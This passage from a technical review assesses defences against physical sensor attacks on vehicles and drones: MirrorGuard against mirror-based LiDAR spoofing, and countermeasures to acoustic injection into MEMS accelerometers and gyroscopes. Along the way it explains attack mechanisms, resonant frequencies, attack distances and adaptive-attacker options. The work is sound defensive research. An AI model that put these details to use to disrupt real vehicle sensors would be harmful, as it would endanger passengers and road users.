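3. **Test these objects.** It checks that the beams pass through the surface, compares the object's brightness with its surroundings and follows it, usually over at least four scans.
4. **Remove the false points.** It deletes the confirmed object and dark points next to it, and continues to follow the object if a scan fails to confirm it.

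A clean mirror reflects roughly 90 percent of the light, so two reflections should leave about 80 percent. The false objects in the recordings were only 14 to 17 percent as bright as their surroundings. Something else must therefore cause most of the dimming, perhaps smooth car paint, which reflects little light back the way it came.

The real data consists of nine recordings from the road study, with three mirror angles and three mirror areas. The researchers labelled the points by hand in 224 scans, including 21,837 points on false objects. They also simulated attacks with the driving simulator CARLA. These are the results for the full program and for versions with some of the tests removed:

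| Version | Real: false points removed | Real: precision | Simulated: false points removed | Simulated: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror outline only | 96.8% | 58.4% | 85.7% | 60.5% |
| Without the opacity test | 96.3% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Without the darkness test | 89.2% | 97.8% | 79.6% | 98.6% |
| Full program | 96.3% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.9% |

Precision is the share of removed points that came from the mirror. In the real recordings, the full program wrongly removed 483 of the 22.9 million points that did not come from the mirror. Most of those 22.9 million points were far from any mirror, so the area behind the detected boards is a harder test. The program wrongly removed 48 of 33,906 points in that area, or 0.14 percent.

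In the recordings with the largest mirrors, a false object blocked the car's path in 41 of 85 scans without MirrorGuard and in one scan with it. In simulated drives at two mirror angles, Autoware stopped for the false object in all 20 attempts without MirrorGuard and in none of the 20 with it. When another car followed, it hit the stopped car in all five attempts without MirrorGuard, and there were no collisions when MirrorGuard was running.

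The researchers compared MirrorGuard with five trained neural networks and other learning programs. The best, LMNet, removed 98.4 percent of the false points with 97.2 percent precision after training on recordings from the same site. LMNet removed only 50 percent when the mirror angle was outside the range of its training data. MirrorGuard needs no training, although the researchers set some of its limits to suit the attack in the road study. Its two backup alarms, one of which uses these limits, contribute little, since MirrorGuard still removed 94.1 percent of the false points without them.

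### False removals and delay

Removing a real obstacle would be worse than stopping for a false one. MirrorGuard removed nothing in 4,844 simulated scans without an attack. In two public recordings of city driving, it removed none of the 64,006 points on objects in the car's path, but it removed parts of three real dark objects elsewhere. These recordings contain only 459 scans, about 46 seconds of driving at ten scans a second, so a program that removed a real obstacle once an hour would probably pass this test.

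In the attack recordings, Autoware's detector found 3,296 real objects without MirrorGuard and 3,275 of them with it, a loss of 21, or 0.6 percent. The paper doesn't show that any of these missed detections would have caused a collision.

The program took 59 milliseconds per scan on average on a server processor without a graphics card, and finished within the available 100 milliseconds in 98.9 percent of scans. It also has to hold back points behind a possible mirror until it has received enough scans. In the simulated drives, these points reached Autoware after 0.73 seconds and all others after 0.13 seconds. About 5 percent of the points in a real scan had the longer delay. A real pedestrian in one of these directions would appear 0.6 seconds late, and a car at 20 km/h travels 3.3 metres in that time.

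### What an adaptive attacker could change

An attacker who knows about the darkness test could use the mirror to reflect a brighter object. The reflection of a white car in one recording was still dark, so the researchers brightened the false points digitally. At twice the recorded brightness, MirrorGuard removed 89 percent of them in the real recordings and 82 percent in simulation. In ten simulated drives, Autoware still didn't stop.

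An operator can turn off the darkness test to handle even brighter objects. With the test off, the method still removed 89.2 percent of the false points in the real recordings at 100 times the original brightness, but the car would lose some protection against ordinary mirrors.

The attacker could also place the false object beside a real one to try to make MirrorGuard delete both. In simulation, MirrorGuard removed at most 7.2 percent of a pedestrian's points and 1.2 percent of a car's, probably too few to prevent detection.

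Hiding the mirror may be more effective, because the program must find the mirror before it can remove the false object. When the researchers deleted 75 percent of the points on the mirror board, the program still removed 89 percent of the false object. They do not report testing a board that returned no light. They made all these changes digitally, so nobody has yet tried to defeat the program with a specially designed mirror on a road.

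Speed also limits MirrorGuard. In simulation, it worked in every drive at 20 and 30 km/h. At 35 km/h, it failed in one of five drives at each of two mirror angles because the false object appeared in only three scans. Such a brief object is also less likely to make the car brake. In these two drives, Autoware's tracking software reported it at most once.

The program covers only flat, stationary mirrors and a single reflecting surface. *MirrorDrift* (2026) describes an attack with a moving mirror, which would require a different model of the reflection. Rain, fog, wet roads and glass buildings also need testing. Glass is a particular concern because it can be partly transparent to the laser. A person behind a bus shelter window produces real points behind a flat surface, but MirrorGuard's opacity test treats such points as false. The brightness and darkness tests might protect the person,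 but the published evaluation doesn't cover this case.

MirrorGuard also doesn't detect objects that a mirror hides. It can delete a false car but can't restore points that the LiDAR never received, so the traffic cone in the road study would have stayed hidden from the LiDAR.

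## Accelerometers: safer amplifiers, filters and sampling

If a car's cameras and LiDAR become unreliable, its motion sensors can track its movement for a short time. But sound can falsify their readings, and the size of the error depends largely on the electronics that process the signal from the sensor's moving mass. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues played sound at 20 models of MEMS accelerometer from five manufacturers. They traced the false readings to two design faults, one in the amplifier and one in the low-pass filter.

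### What the WALNUT tests found

The researchers tested two copies of each model in a soundproof chamber, with an ordinary tweeter hanging 10 centimetres above the sensor. The tweeter played single tones from 2 to 30 kHz at about 110 decibels, which is painfully loud. They took 256 readings at each tone and counted a sensor as affected if the average or spread of the readings changed by at least 0.1 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

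In 15 of the 20 models, the readings fluctuated as if the sensor were shaking. In 13, they shifted to a constant false value, as if the sensor were steadily accelerating. Eleven models showed both effects and three showed neither. The two copies of each model behaved alike.

These percentages are a poor guide to cars. All 15 models with fluctuating readings came from Bosch, STMicroelectronics, InvenSense and Analog Devices, and most of them were for phones, fitness trackers and similar products. The other five were Murata's automotive sensors. These are the results for the six models that the paper lists for use in cars:

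| Accelerometer | Listed use | Largest false reading | Faulty part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog Devices ADXL312 | Car alarms, hill-start assistance | 1.3 g | Amplifier and filter |
| Murata SCA3100 | Automotive | 0.15 g | Amplifier |
| Murata SCA820 | Automotive | 0.13 g | Amplifier |
| Murata SCA610, SCA1000, SCA2100 | Automotive | No response found | None found |

Trippel and colleagues note that most of the unaffected sensors are larger than the affected ones. Heavy damping of the moving mass may also help explain why they were unaffected. A force oscillating at the resonant frequency can move a lightly damped mass ten times as far as a steady force of the same strength would, but it may move a heavily damped mass only half as far as the steady force would.

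The researchers also showed that they could control the readings. They made several sensors output a signal whose graph spelled "WALNUT". They played a music file on a Samsung Galaxy S5 phone that was steering a toy car by tilt. The sound from the phone's speaker falsified its accelerometer readings and made the car drive forwards, stop and reverse. With an external speaker, they made a Fitbit One fitness tracker count 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes while nobody was walking.

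### How clipping creates a constant error

Sound pushes the mass equally far in both directions, so the signal should average zero. But an amplifier can only handle signals within certain limits, which designers usually set to suit the largest acceleration in the sensor's specification. At the resonant frequency, sound can push the signal beyond those limits, and the amplifier clips it.

Suppose the signal swings between +5 g and −5 g, but the amplifier cuts off everything below −3 g. The upper half of each wave is intact and adds 1.59 g to the average over the whole cycle. The clipped lower half subtracts only 1.20 g, so the average is

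1.59 − 1.20 = 0.39 g.

The low-pass filter then removes the fast oscillation but keeps the average, because a constant signal has zero frequency. A stationary sensor therefore outputs a steady 0.39 g, about the deceleration of a car braking firmly.

If the amplifier clipped both halves of the wave equally, the average would stay at zero, but Trippel and colleagues point out that amplifiers can clip unevenly because of how they are built. Gravity or real braking along an axis also shifts the whole wave towards one limit, so even an amplifier with equal limits can produce an error on that axis.

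Louder sound causes more clipping and a larger error, regardless of when the sensor takes samples. The researchers could therefore control the readings of sensors with this fault for as long as the sound played.

### How sampling creates a slow false signal

The other fault occurs when the low-pass filter lets some of the oscillation through to the sampler, which misses everything between its readings. In *Un-Rocking Drones* (2023), Jeong, Kim and colleagues give the example of a 5,040-hertz oscillation sampled 250 times a second. Between two samples, the mass completes

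5,040 / 250 = 20.16 cycles.

The 20 whole cycles leave no trace in the data. Each sample simply catches the wave 0.16 of a cycle further along than the one before, so the samples trace out a wave of

0.16 × 250 = 40 hertz.

This effect is called aliasing. The closer the sound's frequency is to a multiple of the sampling rate, the slower the false signal becomes. A sound at 5,001 hertz would produce a false signal of one cycle per second, as if the car were gently speeding up and slowing down. At exactly 5,000 hertz, every sample would catch the same point of the wave, so the error would be constant.

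Once the false signal is this slow, a digital filter can't remove it without also removing real motion, so the analogue filter has to block the oscillation before sampling. In the vulnerable models it didn't, probably because the resonant frequency lay in the filter's transition band, the range between the frequencies it passes and those it blocks.

Such an error is harder to hold steady than one caused by clipping. Trippel and colleagues controlled two digital accelerometers for only one or two seconds because the sensors' internal clocks were imprecise. They controlled two analogue models, connected to a more accurate external sampler, for tens of seconds. The survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) also attributes the limited duration of control to drifting sampling rates.

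### Repairing the amplifier and the filter

The direct remedy for clipping is an amplifier that can handle the largest signal the mass produces at resonance. In the example above, a lower limit of −5 g would keep the average at zero, and the low-pass filter could then remove the whole oscillation. A larger amplifier takes up more space on the chip and uses more power, which raises the sensor's cost. EE Journal (2017) adds that it isn't easy to build an amplifier that both detects delicate signals and tolerates resonance.

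Designers can instead put a filter in front of the amplifier, either a low-pass filter or one that blocks only a band around the resonant frequency. This needs more components but not necessarily more power. Trippel and colleagues say some designs already include such a filter, citing a 2002 paper on overloaded accelerometers in airbag systems. So the car industry has long known about clipping as a reliability problem, though not as a form of attack.

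For aliasing, the usual rule is that the low-pass filter's cutoff should be below half the sampling rate. Most of the sensors in the WALNUT tests took fewer than 1,500 samples a second, which means a cutoff below 750 hertz. Most of them resonated above 2,500 hertz, so there is room for the filter to work. But a filter weakens signals only gradually above its cutoff, so a correct cutoff doesn't guarantee protection. For a resonant frequency of 5,000 hertz, standard filter formulas give these values:

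| Filter | Share of the oscillation passed | Delay to slow signals |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, cutoff 750 Hz | 15% | 0.2 ms |
| Second-order, cutoff 750 Hz | 2% | 0.3 ms |
| Fourth-order, cutoff 750 Hz | 0.05% | 0.6 ms |
| One stage, cutoff 100 Hz | 2% | 1.6 ms |

If sound produces an oscillation of 5 g, the simplest filter in the table passes 0.75 g to the sampler, even though its cutoff follows the rule. The fourth-order filter passes only 0.0025 g, but it needs more components. Trippel and colleagues object that these add little or no benefit beyond stopping this attack.

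Lowering the cutoff is simpler, but it removes real vibrations above the new limit. How much this matters depends on what the sensor is for. A navigation system can easily tolerate a delay of 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h moves about 2 centimetres. An airbag sensor typically has to record signals of several hundred hertz to recognise the start of a crash, so a cutoff of 100 hertz would be too low.

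Stiffer springs would move the resonant frequency farther above the cutoff but make the accelerometer less sensitive. Foam or another sound-absorbing cover would help against both faults by weakening the sound before it reaches the mass.

### Sampling at random times

A manufacturer can't replace the amplifiers and filters in sensors it has already sold. Trippel and colleagues therefore developed two methods that change only the timing of the samples.

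Random sampling adds an unpredictable delay before each sample, of up to one full cycle of the resonant frequency, or 200 microseconds at 5,000 hertz. The car's real acceleration hardly changes in that time, but the samples fall at random points of the false oscillation, so on average half are too high and half too low. A moving average over several samples removes most of the error.

How long the average has to be is a weakness of the method. Random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of samples, so an oscillation of 1 g at 250 samples a second leaves:

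| Samples averaged | Typical remaining error | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 g | 6 ms |
| 16 | 0.18 g | 30 ms |
| 100 | 0.07 g | 198 ms |

Averaging 100 samples also smooths out any real motion faster than about one cycle per second, so the output responds much too slowly for a system that has to react to a skid. A sensor that samples faster could average as many readings with less delay.

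The method can also make a different kind of attack easier. Jeong and colleagues simulated sound attacks on drones. When the sampling was perfectly regular, most of the drones kept flying, because aliasing turned the sound into a signal at a frequency such as 100 hertz, and a digital filter removed everything above 30 hertz. In the same attacks on real flight-control hardware, the sampling intervals varied by about 0.46 milliseconds, which spread the false signal over all frequencies from 0 to 125 hertz, and every drone crashed.

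Random sampling creates the same irregularity on purpose. If it spreads the signal evenly over 125 hertz, a 30-hertz filter passes 24 percent of its power, or about half its amplitude. An attacker can no longer choose a particular false reading, but almost any tone near the resonant frequency adds noise that the filter can't fully remove. Jeong and colleagues therefore warn that random sampling may stop spoofing but leave a drone more vulnerable to disruption. The same objection applies to any control system that responds to the noise, including one in a car.

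The paper's instructions for sensors with several resonant frequencies also seem to contain an error. They set the longest delay to one cycle of the frequencies' least common multiple. For resonances at 4,000 and 5,000 hertz, that multiple is 20,000 hertz and the longest delay is 50 microseconds, only a fifth of a cycle at 4,000 hertz. Averaging over such a short part of the wave can leave 94 percent of a constant error. The delay needs to cover a whole number of cycles of both frequencies, which in this example takes 1 millisecond, or four cycles at 4,000 hertz and five at 5,000 hertz.

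### Sampling in pairs

The other method takes two samples half a resonance cycle apart and averages them. At 5,000 hertz, the gap is 100 microseconds. Suppose the true acceleration is s, and the sound adds an oscillation of size A that is at phase φ when the sensor takes the first sample. The two samples are

first sample = s + A cos φ

second sample = s + A cos(φ + 180°) = s − A cos φ

and their average is exactly s. If the car is braking at 0.3 g and the sound adds 0.8 g to the first sample, the readings are 1.1 g and −0.5 g, which average 0.3 g.

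The cancellation is exact only if the sound matches the frequency for which the designer set the gap. If the two differ by a fraction d, the wave moves through slightly more or less than half a cycle between the samples, and the largest remaining error is

A × sin(90° × d).

A 2 percent mismatch, such as a 5,100-hertz tone against a gap set for 5,000 hertz, leaves about 3 percent of the oscillation (sin 1.8°), so an error of 0.8 g falls to 0.025 g.

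An adaptive attacker would choose the tone farthest from the designer's frequency that the sensor still responds to. Along one axis, the ADXL337 responded to sound between 2.85 and 3.1 kHz, so a gap between samples set for the middle of this range leaves at most 7 percent of the error. The LIS344ALH from STMicroelectronics responded over a much wider range, from 2.2 to 6.6 kHz, and a gap set for the middle leaves up to 71 percent at either end. The mass probably swings less at the edges of its range, which would reduce the error somewhat. Still, paired sampling is much better suited to a sensor with a narrow resonance.

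Different axes can also need different gaps between samples. Two samples half a cycle apart at 5 kHz are a full cycle apart at 10 kHz, so a 10 kHz oscillation has the same value in both and doesn't cancel. The ADXL312 has this problem because it resonates at roughly 3 to 5 kHz along two axes and at about 10 kHz along the third.

Paired sampling affects the real signal much less than random sampling does. At 5,000 hertz, it adds a delay of 50 microseconds and weakens a real 100-hertz vibration by about 0.05 percent. However, it doubles the number of samples, and the gap has to be accurate. An error of 5 microseconds in a 100-microsecond gap has the same effect as a 5 percent frequency mismatch and leaves about 8 percent of the oscillation. The 0.46-millisecond timing irregularity that Jeong and colleagues measured would make the method useless, so the sensor needs a hardware timer to set the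 gap.

### What the sampling tests showed

Trippel and colleagues tested both methods on the ADXL337 and the LIS344ALH. They used sound to make the readings jump between two false values, then switched on each method. Both methods weakened the false signal on both sensors, but the paper shows this only in graphs, without percentages. The sensors weren't moving, so the tests don't show how well either method preserves the signal from a car's real motion.

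(The paper's account of the paired test gives the gap as a full resonance cycle. This is probably a slip, because its formula uses half a cycle and samples a full cycle apart wouldn't cancel anything.)

Neither method can correct the error from clipping, because the amplifier turns the oscillation into a constant error before the signal is sampled. In the clipping example, both samples in a pair would be 0.39 g too high, and so would their average. Sampling therefore cannot completely fix the 13 models with an amplifier fault.

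Sampling can't easily protect many of the others either, because software has to control exactly when the sensor takes each sample. Software can do this with an analogue accelerometer connected to a separate sampler, but a digital accelerometer has its sampler on the same chip. Of the 15 models with a filter fault, only the two in the test were analogue. The paper concludes that its software can protect every accelerometer with this fault, which seems too broad, because for most digital sensors the manufacturer would have to build the method into a new chip.

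A sensor could also detect an attack by sampling at two rates. If it sampled the same 5,040-hertz oscillation 250 and 260 times a second, the false signal would appear at 40 hertz in the first set of data and 100 hertz in the second. Real motion below 100 hertz would appear at the same frequency in both. This method requires a second sampler and doesn't reveal a constant error caused by clipping, which would look the same at any rate.

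The University of Michigan applied for a patent on the random and paired methods. The patent, *Protecting motion sensors from acoustic injection attack*, also covers gyroscopes, pressure sensors and microphones that sound at a known frequency can disturb. In *Using Sound to Hack Critical Vehicle Sensors* (2017), the university said the invention was of particular interest to the car industry and described it as software that can "effectively detect and prevent malicious acoustic interference". This overstates the results, since the software can't prevent errors caused by clipping. The university's licensing page, *Methods and Systems to Protect MEMS Sensors from Intentional Acoustic Interference*, lists self-driving cars among the invention's uses but reports no tests on a vehicle.

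### What sensor makers have changed

Four of the five manufacturers, all except Murata, confirmed the design faults, according to *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Bosch and STMicroelectronics told EE Journal that they were working on a solution but declined to describe it. InvenSense said in the alert, without giving figures, that successive generations of its sensors had become less sensitive to vibration. It advised designers to protect critical devices in other ways as well.

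Analog Devices, which published the most detailed response, argued that the sound mainly shakes the circuit board, which then shakes the sensor, and that the boards in the WALNUT tests may have been poorly sized and mounted. A board's bending rises roughly with the fourth power of the distance between its mounting points, so halving that distance would reduce the bending to about a sixteenth. The company also recommended thicker boards, damping material and low-pass filters.

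The WALNUT tests partly support this. The same InvenSense accelerometer gave false readings of up to 2 g inside a Galaxy S5 but only 0.4 g inside a Galaxy Note 3, so the surrounding device affects the size of the error. But the sensor's resonant frequency was nearly the same in both phones and on its own, which suggests that the sensor determines which sounds are dangerous. Better mounting can weaken the vibration, but it doesn't correct a faulty amplifier or filter.

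Analog Devices also wrote that excessive vibration would push the output out of range and trigger the system's error detection. This may be true of some failures, but clipping can produce a reading well within the normal range, like the 0.39 g in the example. A circuit that detects clipping at the amplifier, before the low-pass filter, would be more reliable. It could mark the reading as invalid, though it couldn't recover the true acceleration.

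Little information is available about later products. According to a reply in *MEMs Resonance from Acoustic Injection*, an undated discussion on Bosch Sensortec's forum, the BMI088 is the company's only model with mechanical damping against vibration. The reply suggests that this model would resist sound attacks, but gives no test results. Bosch Sensortec makes sensors for consumer products, and Bosch's automotive sensors are a separate product line.

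*Siren Song* (2025) reports that sound attacks still work on accelerometers in virtual and augmented reality headsets. *Banshee* (2026) models how sound at a gyroscope's resonant frequency can register as motion and turn a drone's stabilised camera the wrong way. No one seems to have published a sound test of a newer automotive accelerometer, so it is unclear whether current models have either fault.

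### How far the results apply to cars

The largest difference between the laboratory and a road is distance. Sound pressure from a small speaker is inversely proportional to distance, so at 10 metres it is a hundredth of its value at 10 centimetres. If the false reading shrinks in proportion to the pressure, the ADXL312's 1.3 g becomes 0.013 g. To restore the 1.3 g reading, an attacker would need a speaker with 10,000 times the power, and more still because the car's body and the sensor's housing absorb some of the sound. An error caused by clipping falls faster, because it disappears once the signal is within the amplifier's limits.

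A car's own speakers are much closer. Trippel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could take over a car's multimedia software or trick somebody into playing a harmful music file. At 1 metre, the same calculation gives 0.13 g if the speaker is as loud as the one in the laboratory. Most of the accelerometers resonated at audible frequencies, so passengers would probably notice a piercing tone, but nobody would hear it in an empty driverless car. The phone that steered the toy car is an extreme case because its speaker and sensor share the same small housing.

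An attacker would also have difficulty controlling a slow false signal. According to *TPatch* (2024), they would have to monitor the victim car's sensor readings in real time to stay synchronised with the sampling. Clipping doesn't require this, so the amplifier is the more important part to repair.

The effect of a false reading depends on which system uses it. A hill-start system measures the slope from the direction of gravity, so an error of 0.15 g on level ground would look like a slope of about 9 degrees and might make the car hold its brakes unnecessarily. IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* notes that accelerometers also trigger airbags, but an airbag typically needs readings of tens of g and agreement from a second sensor before it fires. None of the automotive models in the WALNUT tests came close to readings that high.

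In navigation, even a small constant error builds up quickly. In ten seconds, an uncorrected error of 0.15 g would change the car's estimated speed by 53 km/h and its estimated position by 74 metres. Wheel-speed sensors and satellite positioning would normally reveal the error long before then. Zhang and colleagues also note that sensor fusion reduces the effect of such attacks on deployed systems.

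A disagreement between sensors helps only if the car acts on it. *HEMA* (2025) describes a platform for teaching students about sound attacks. In one of its scenarios, the wheel-speed readings contradict the false motion data, but the vehicle still moves erratically because it has no effective countermeasure. Wheel-speed sensors are also least reliable when the wheels spin or lock on ice. The car then depends more on its motion sensors, so a false acceleration reading would be harder to detect and more dangerous.

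## Gyroscopes: sound shields and recovery of the true signal

Sound can also falsify the readings of a gyroscope, which a car relies on in a skid. In 2015, Son, Shin and colleagues made a drone crash by playing a tone at the resonant frequency of its gyroscope (*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*). Heavy damping, which may protect some accelerometers, would make a gyroscope useless. Other defences keep the sound away from the sensor, subtract its effect, or use software to detect false readings and estimate the true ones.

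### The drone experiments

The researchers tested 15 models of MEMS gyroscope from four manufacturers by playing single tones from a speaker 10 centimetres above each chip. The tones ranged from 100 Hz to 30 kHz at about 90 decibels, roughly as loud as a hair dryer. Seven models resonated. Three from STMicroelectronics did so at about 8 or 20 kHz, and four from InvenSense did so between 25.8 and 28.6 kHz, which is too high for people to hear. In the worst case, the readings of a stationary chip fluctuated 31 times as much as normal.

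Some of the other eight models may have needed louder sound. One of them, the ADXRS610 from Analog Devices, should resonate at about 14.5 kHz according to its datasheet. In *Mitigation of the Effects of High Levels of High-Frequency Noise on MEMS*, Soobramaney (2013) tested seven units of a similar model, the ADXRS652, with sound at 115 to 123 decibels. All seven gave false readings at around 15 kHz.

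For the flight tests, Son and colleagues built two drones and fixed a small speaker 10 centimetres above each gyroscope. The first drone, which had an STMicroelectronics gyroscope, crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software didn't check the gyroscope readings, so the false ones made the motor commands swing between minimum and maximum. The second drone, which had an InvenSense gyroscope, kept flying. The sound affected only its readings of rotation about the vertical axis, which the drone also measured with a magnetometer, an electronic compass. A car's stability control depends mainly on rotation about that axis.

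The researchers estimated that 108.5 decibels at the drone would be enough to bring it down. A loudspeaker that produces 140 decibels at 1 metre could therefore attack from 37.6 metres:

140 − 20 × log₁₀(37.6) = 108.5 decibels.

This leaves out absorption by the air, which matters most for ultrasound. Air at room temperature absorbs about 0.8 decibels per metre at 27 kHz, so an attack that needed the same sound level at the sensor would work from only about 12 metres.

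### Why damping would ruin a gyroscope

The Coriolis force that a gyroscope measures is tiny:

force = 2 × mass × rotation rate × speed of the mass.

To get a measurable movement from the Coriolis force, designers let the gyroscope's mass vibrate in a near vacuum with almost no damping. They also tune its sideways resonant frequency close to the frequency of the driven vibration. In Soobramaney's computer model, a mass of 10 micrograms swings 23 micrometres either way at 14 kHz. Rotation at 57 degrees per second, faster than almost any car turns, moves it sideways by only 0.9 micrometres. Even that small movement depends on very light damping, which lets a force at the resonant frequency move the mass about 1,760 times as far as a steady force would. Sound at the resonant frequency is amplified in the same way.

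Making the damping 100 times stronger would make sound a bigger problem. With the same driving force, the mass would vibrate at a hundredth of the speed, so the Coriolis force would also fall to a hundredth. The extra damping would then weaken the sideways response to that force by another factor of 100. The rotation signal would therefore be 10,000 times weaker, but the effect of sound would be only 100 times weaker.

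The loss is smaller in real sensors than in the model, but the basic conflict remains. In the model, both vibrations have exactly the same frequency, while designers usually separate them by about 100 hertz so that the sensor can follow changes in rotation. Manufacturers often choose resonant frequencies above the range of human hearing, which protects against everyday noise but not against an ultrasonic loudspeaker.

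### How a shield weakens sound

Foam and felt absorb sound because friction turns the energy of the air moving back and forth through their narrow pores into heat. Soobramaney calculated that 10 millimetres of nickel-fibre felt absorbs at least 90 percent of sound energy above 6 kHz. Lower frequencies need a thicker layer because their wavelengths are longer.

A solid wall of plastic or metal mostly reflects sound because it is much heavier than air and hardly moves. Doubling its mass roughly halves the sound pressure that gets through, except at frequencies where the wall resonates.

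Neither kind of cover stops vibration that reaches the sensor through its circuit board. Reducing that vibration requires a soft mount, which follows the car's slow movements but not fast vibration. A mount with a resonant frequency of 1,000 hertz and a damping ratio of 0.15, about what Soobramaney measured in nickel felt, would pass 2 percent of a 15,000-hertz vibration. However, it would make a 1,000-hertz vibration about 3.5 times stronger, so designers have to choose a resonant frequency at which the car vibrates little.

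Engineers measure the effect of a shield in decibels:

attenuation = 20 × log₁₀(sound pressure without shield / sound pressure with shield).

A 20-decibel shield reduces the sound pressure to a tenth. To compensate, the attacker has to produce ten times the pressure, which takes 100 times the power, or come within a tenth of the distance. The loudspeaker that could bring down the drone from 37.6 metres would have to be within 3.8 metres.

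### What the covers achieved

Son and colleagues put a paper box, an acrylic panel, an aluminium plate and foam between the speaker and an STMicroelectronics gyroscope. They report that all four materials performed about equally well, but give no separate figures for them. The covers reduced the sound's effect on the sensor's three axes to 24, 16 and 60 percent of its original value.

The covers may have worked better than these percentages suggest, because a gyroscope's readings fluctuate slightly even in silence. In the earlier tests of the same model, sound multiplied this fluctuation by 3.8, 8.2 and 1.6 on the three axes. Removing the sound completely would have reduced the fluctuation to about 26, 12 and 65 percent of its level under sound. If the cover test used the same measure, even the paper box stopped nearly all of the effect, and the sound was too weak to reveal differences between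 the materials.

The researchers also cite a 2009 thesis by Roth for the claim that one-inch-thick foam reduces sound by about 120 decibels. That would cut the sound pressure to a millionth of its original level, which isn't credible. According to Soobramaney, Roth's foams weakened the sound's effect on gyroscopes to varying degrees but didn't eliminate it.

Soobramaney's own covers had walls of nickel felt 12 millimetres thick. He made four versions with different fibres and tried each on seven gyroscopes. The covers reduced the false readings by 25 to 90 percent, averaging 65 percent. The averages for the four felts were similar, at 60 to 72 percent, but those for the seven gyroscopes ranged from 41 to 84 percent. How tightly the cover fitted each circuit board may therefore have mattered more than the type of fibre. *KITE* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) says that advanced materials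 of this kind reduce sound by 90 percent, but that figure was the best of Soobramaney's 28 results.

An ordinary housing gives less protection. In 50 trials reported in *ESP Spoofing* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2022), a plastic shell reduced a gyroscope's false readings by 49 percent on average. Son and colleagues expected the compact casing of an iPhone 5s to protect its gyroscope, but they report no test of the phone. Gao and colleagues later controlled the gyroscope in a Huawei P40 phone from 10.3 metres away with a 30-watt speaker.

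Acoustic metamaterials, whose effect on sound comes mainly from their shape rather than their material, may offer more protection. *Sound Attenuation Using MEMS Fabricated Acoustic Metamaterials* proposes a gyroscope cover made from microscopic cavities that resonate like a bottle when someone blows across its top. Soobramaney reports that a silicon cube of this kind reduced sound by 18 decibels at 14.5 kHz. However, a cover tuned to one frequency could easily miss a gyroscope's resonant frequency, since his seven gyroscopes of the same model resonated at frequencies from 14.5 to 15.2 kHz.

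*Design and Analysis of Acoustic Metamaterials in Order to Isolate Microelectromechanical Systems* (Griffin, 2021) describes a one-inch-thick wall with perforated nozzles and connected cavities that blocks a wider range of frequencies. A flat panel reduced sound by about 34 decibels on average, compared with 16 for a plain control panel. A complete sphere reduced it by about 28 decibels. Both worked best between 2 and 20 kHz, which doesn't include the resonant frequencies of the InvenSense gyroscopes.

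The last column of this table shows how far away the 140-decibel loudspeaker could be and still bring down the drone:

| Cover | Reduction | Attenuation | Attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 dB | 37.6 m |
| Plastic shell | 49% | 6 dB | 19 m |
| Nickel felt, average | 65% | 9 dB | 13 m |
| Nickel felt, best result | 90% | 20 dB | 3.6 m |
| Silicon cavities, at 14.5 kHz | 87% | 18 dB | 4.7 m |
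| Metamaterial sphere | 96% | 28 dB | 1.5 m |

The comparison is rough because the figures for plastic and felt are reductions in false readings, while those in the last two rows are reductions in sound pressure. The distances are also based on the assumptions that each cover would work equally well at the drone's resonant frequency and that false readings are proportional to sound pressure.

### Gaps, heat and vibration through the mounting

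Even a small gap can make a sound cover much less effective. A 30-decibel cover passes 0.1 percent of the sound energy that strikes it. If openings make up 1 percent of its surface and all the sound that strikes them gets in, the cover passes about 1.1 percent, and its attenuation falls to less than 20 decibels.

Soobramaney's covers had no effect at first because their undersides weren't flat, which let sound leak in along the circuit board. They worked only after he pressed them down with a weight. *Architected lattices for simultaneous broadband attenuation of airborne sound and mechanical vibrations* (2018) likewise reports that an air opening made a solid block of plastic a much poorer sound shield. Soobramaney's metal felt also short-circuited nearby components until he insulated them.

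A sealed cover also traps heat, which can shift a gyroscope's readings. Son and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and Jeong and colleagues all mention this problem, but none gives a temperature. A gyroscope that uses 20 milliwatts would probably warm by only a few degrees under a centimetre of felt. A whole covered circuit board with a processor on it would warm much more. Griffin's design lets air through, so it doesn't trap heat.

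Size and weight are more serious drawbacks for drones than for cars. A chip 5 millimetres wide takes up 29 millimetres with a felt cover and about 56 with Griffin's wall around it. A car has room for either, though the manufacturer might have to redesign the control unit that contains the gyroscope.

Vibration through the mounting is harder to stop than airborne sound. Gao and colleagues consider an attacker who can touch the vehicle once to attach a small vibrating device to its shell. In their test on a metal plate, a microphone touching the plate recorded 73.7 decibels, while one in the air recorded 48.8, barely above the quiet room's 46.6. A foam cover around the sensor would do little against such an attack, and people nearby probably wouldn't hear it.

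Some materials also block sound but not vibration. The lattice in the 2018 paper did so at 2 kHz, although it blocked both in other frequency ranges. *Microfibrous Mesh and Polymer Damping of Micromachined Vibration Isolators* (Bottenfield, Bond and colleagues, 2021) describes a silicon mount for a small packaged sensor, 9 millimetres square and damped with metal mesh or soft polymer. A car's gyroscope would need both a mount like this and a sound cover.

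No one seems to have published a test of a sound shield on a moving car. *Banshee*, the 2026 paper on stabilised drone cameras, lists foam, metal-fibre fabric and metamaterials as possible defences, but warns that strong sound may still get through.

### An attack on a car's stability program

An electronic stability program uses the steering angle and speed to calculate how fast the car should be turning, and compares this with the gyroscope's reading. If the car turns too much or too little, the program brakes individual wheels to correct it. A false reading could make the program brake a wheel when the car is driving normally.

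Hong and colleagues tested this with a real gyroscope chip and a simulated car. They played a 26.5 kHz tone at the chip from a 15-watt speaker and fed the chip's readings into the simulation. At 100 km/h on a straight road, the car veered to the right. During a lane change at the same speed, its tail swung out so far that the researchers saw a great risk of rollover.

The experiment shows that the stability program is a plausible target, but it is weak evidence of the danger to real cars. The largest false reading was about 2 degrees (presumably per second), which a production stability program would probably tolerate without braking hard. The researchers tested consumer chips rather than a particular car's gyroscope. Moving the speaker from 10 to 40 centimetres away reduced the false reading by only 7.2 percent, although the sound pressure should have fallen by about 75 percent. The chip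 may have been saturated, so this result can't be used to estimate the effect at road distances.

A second sensor could reveal the false rotation. A car that really turns at 2 degrees per second at 100 km/h has a sideways acceleration of

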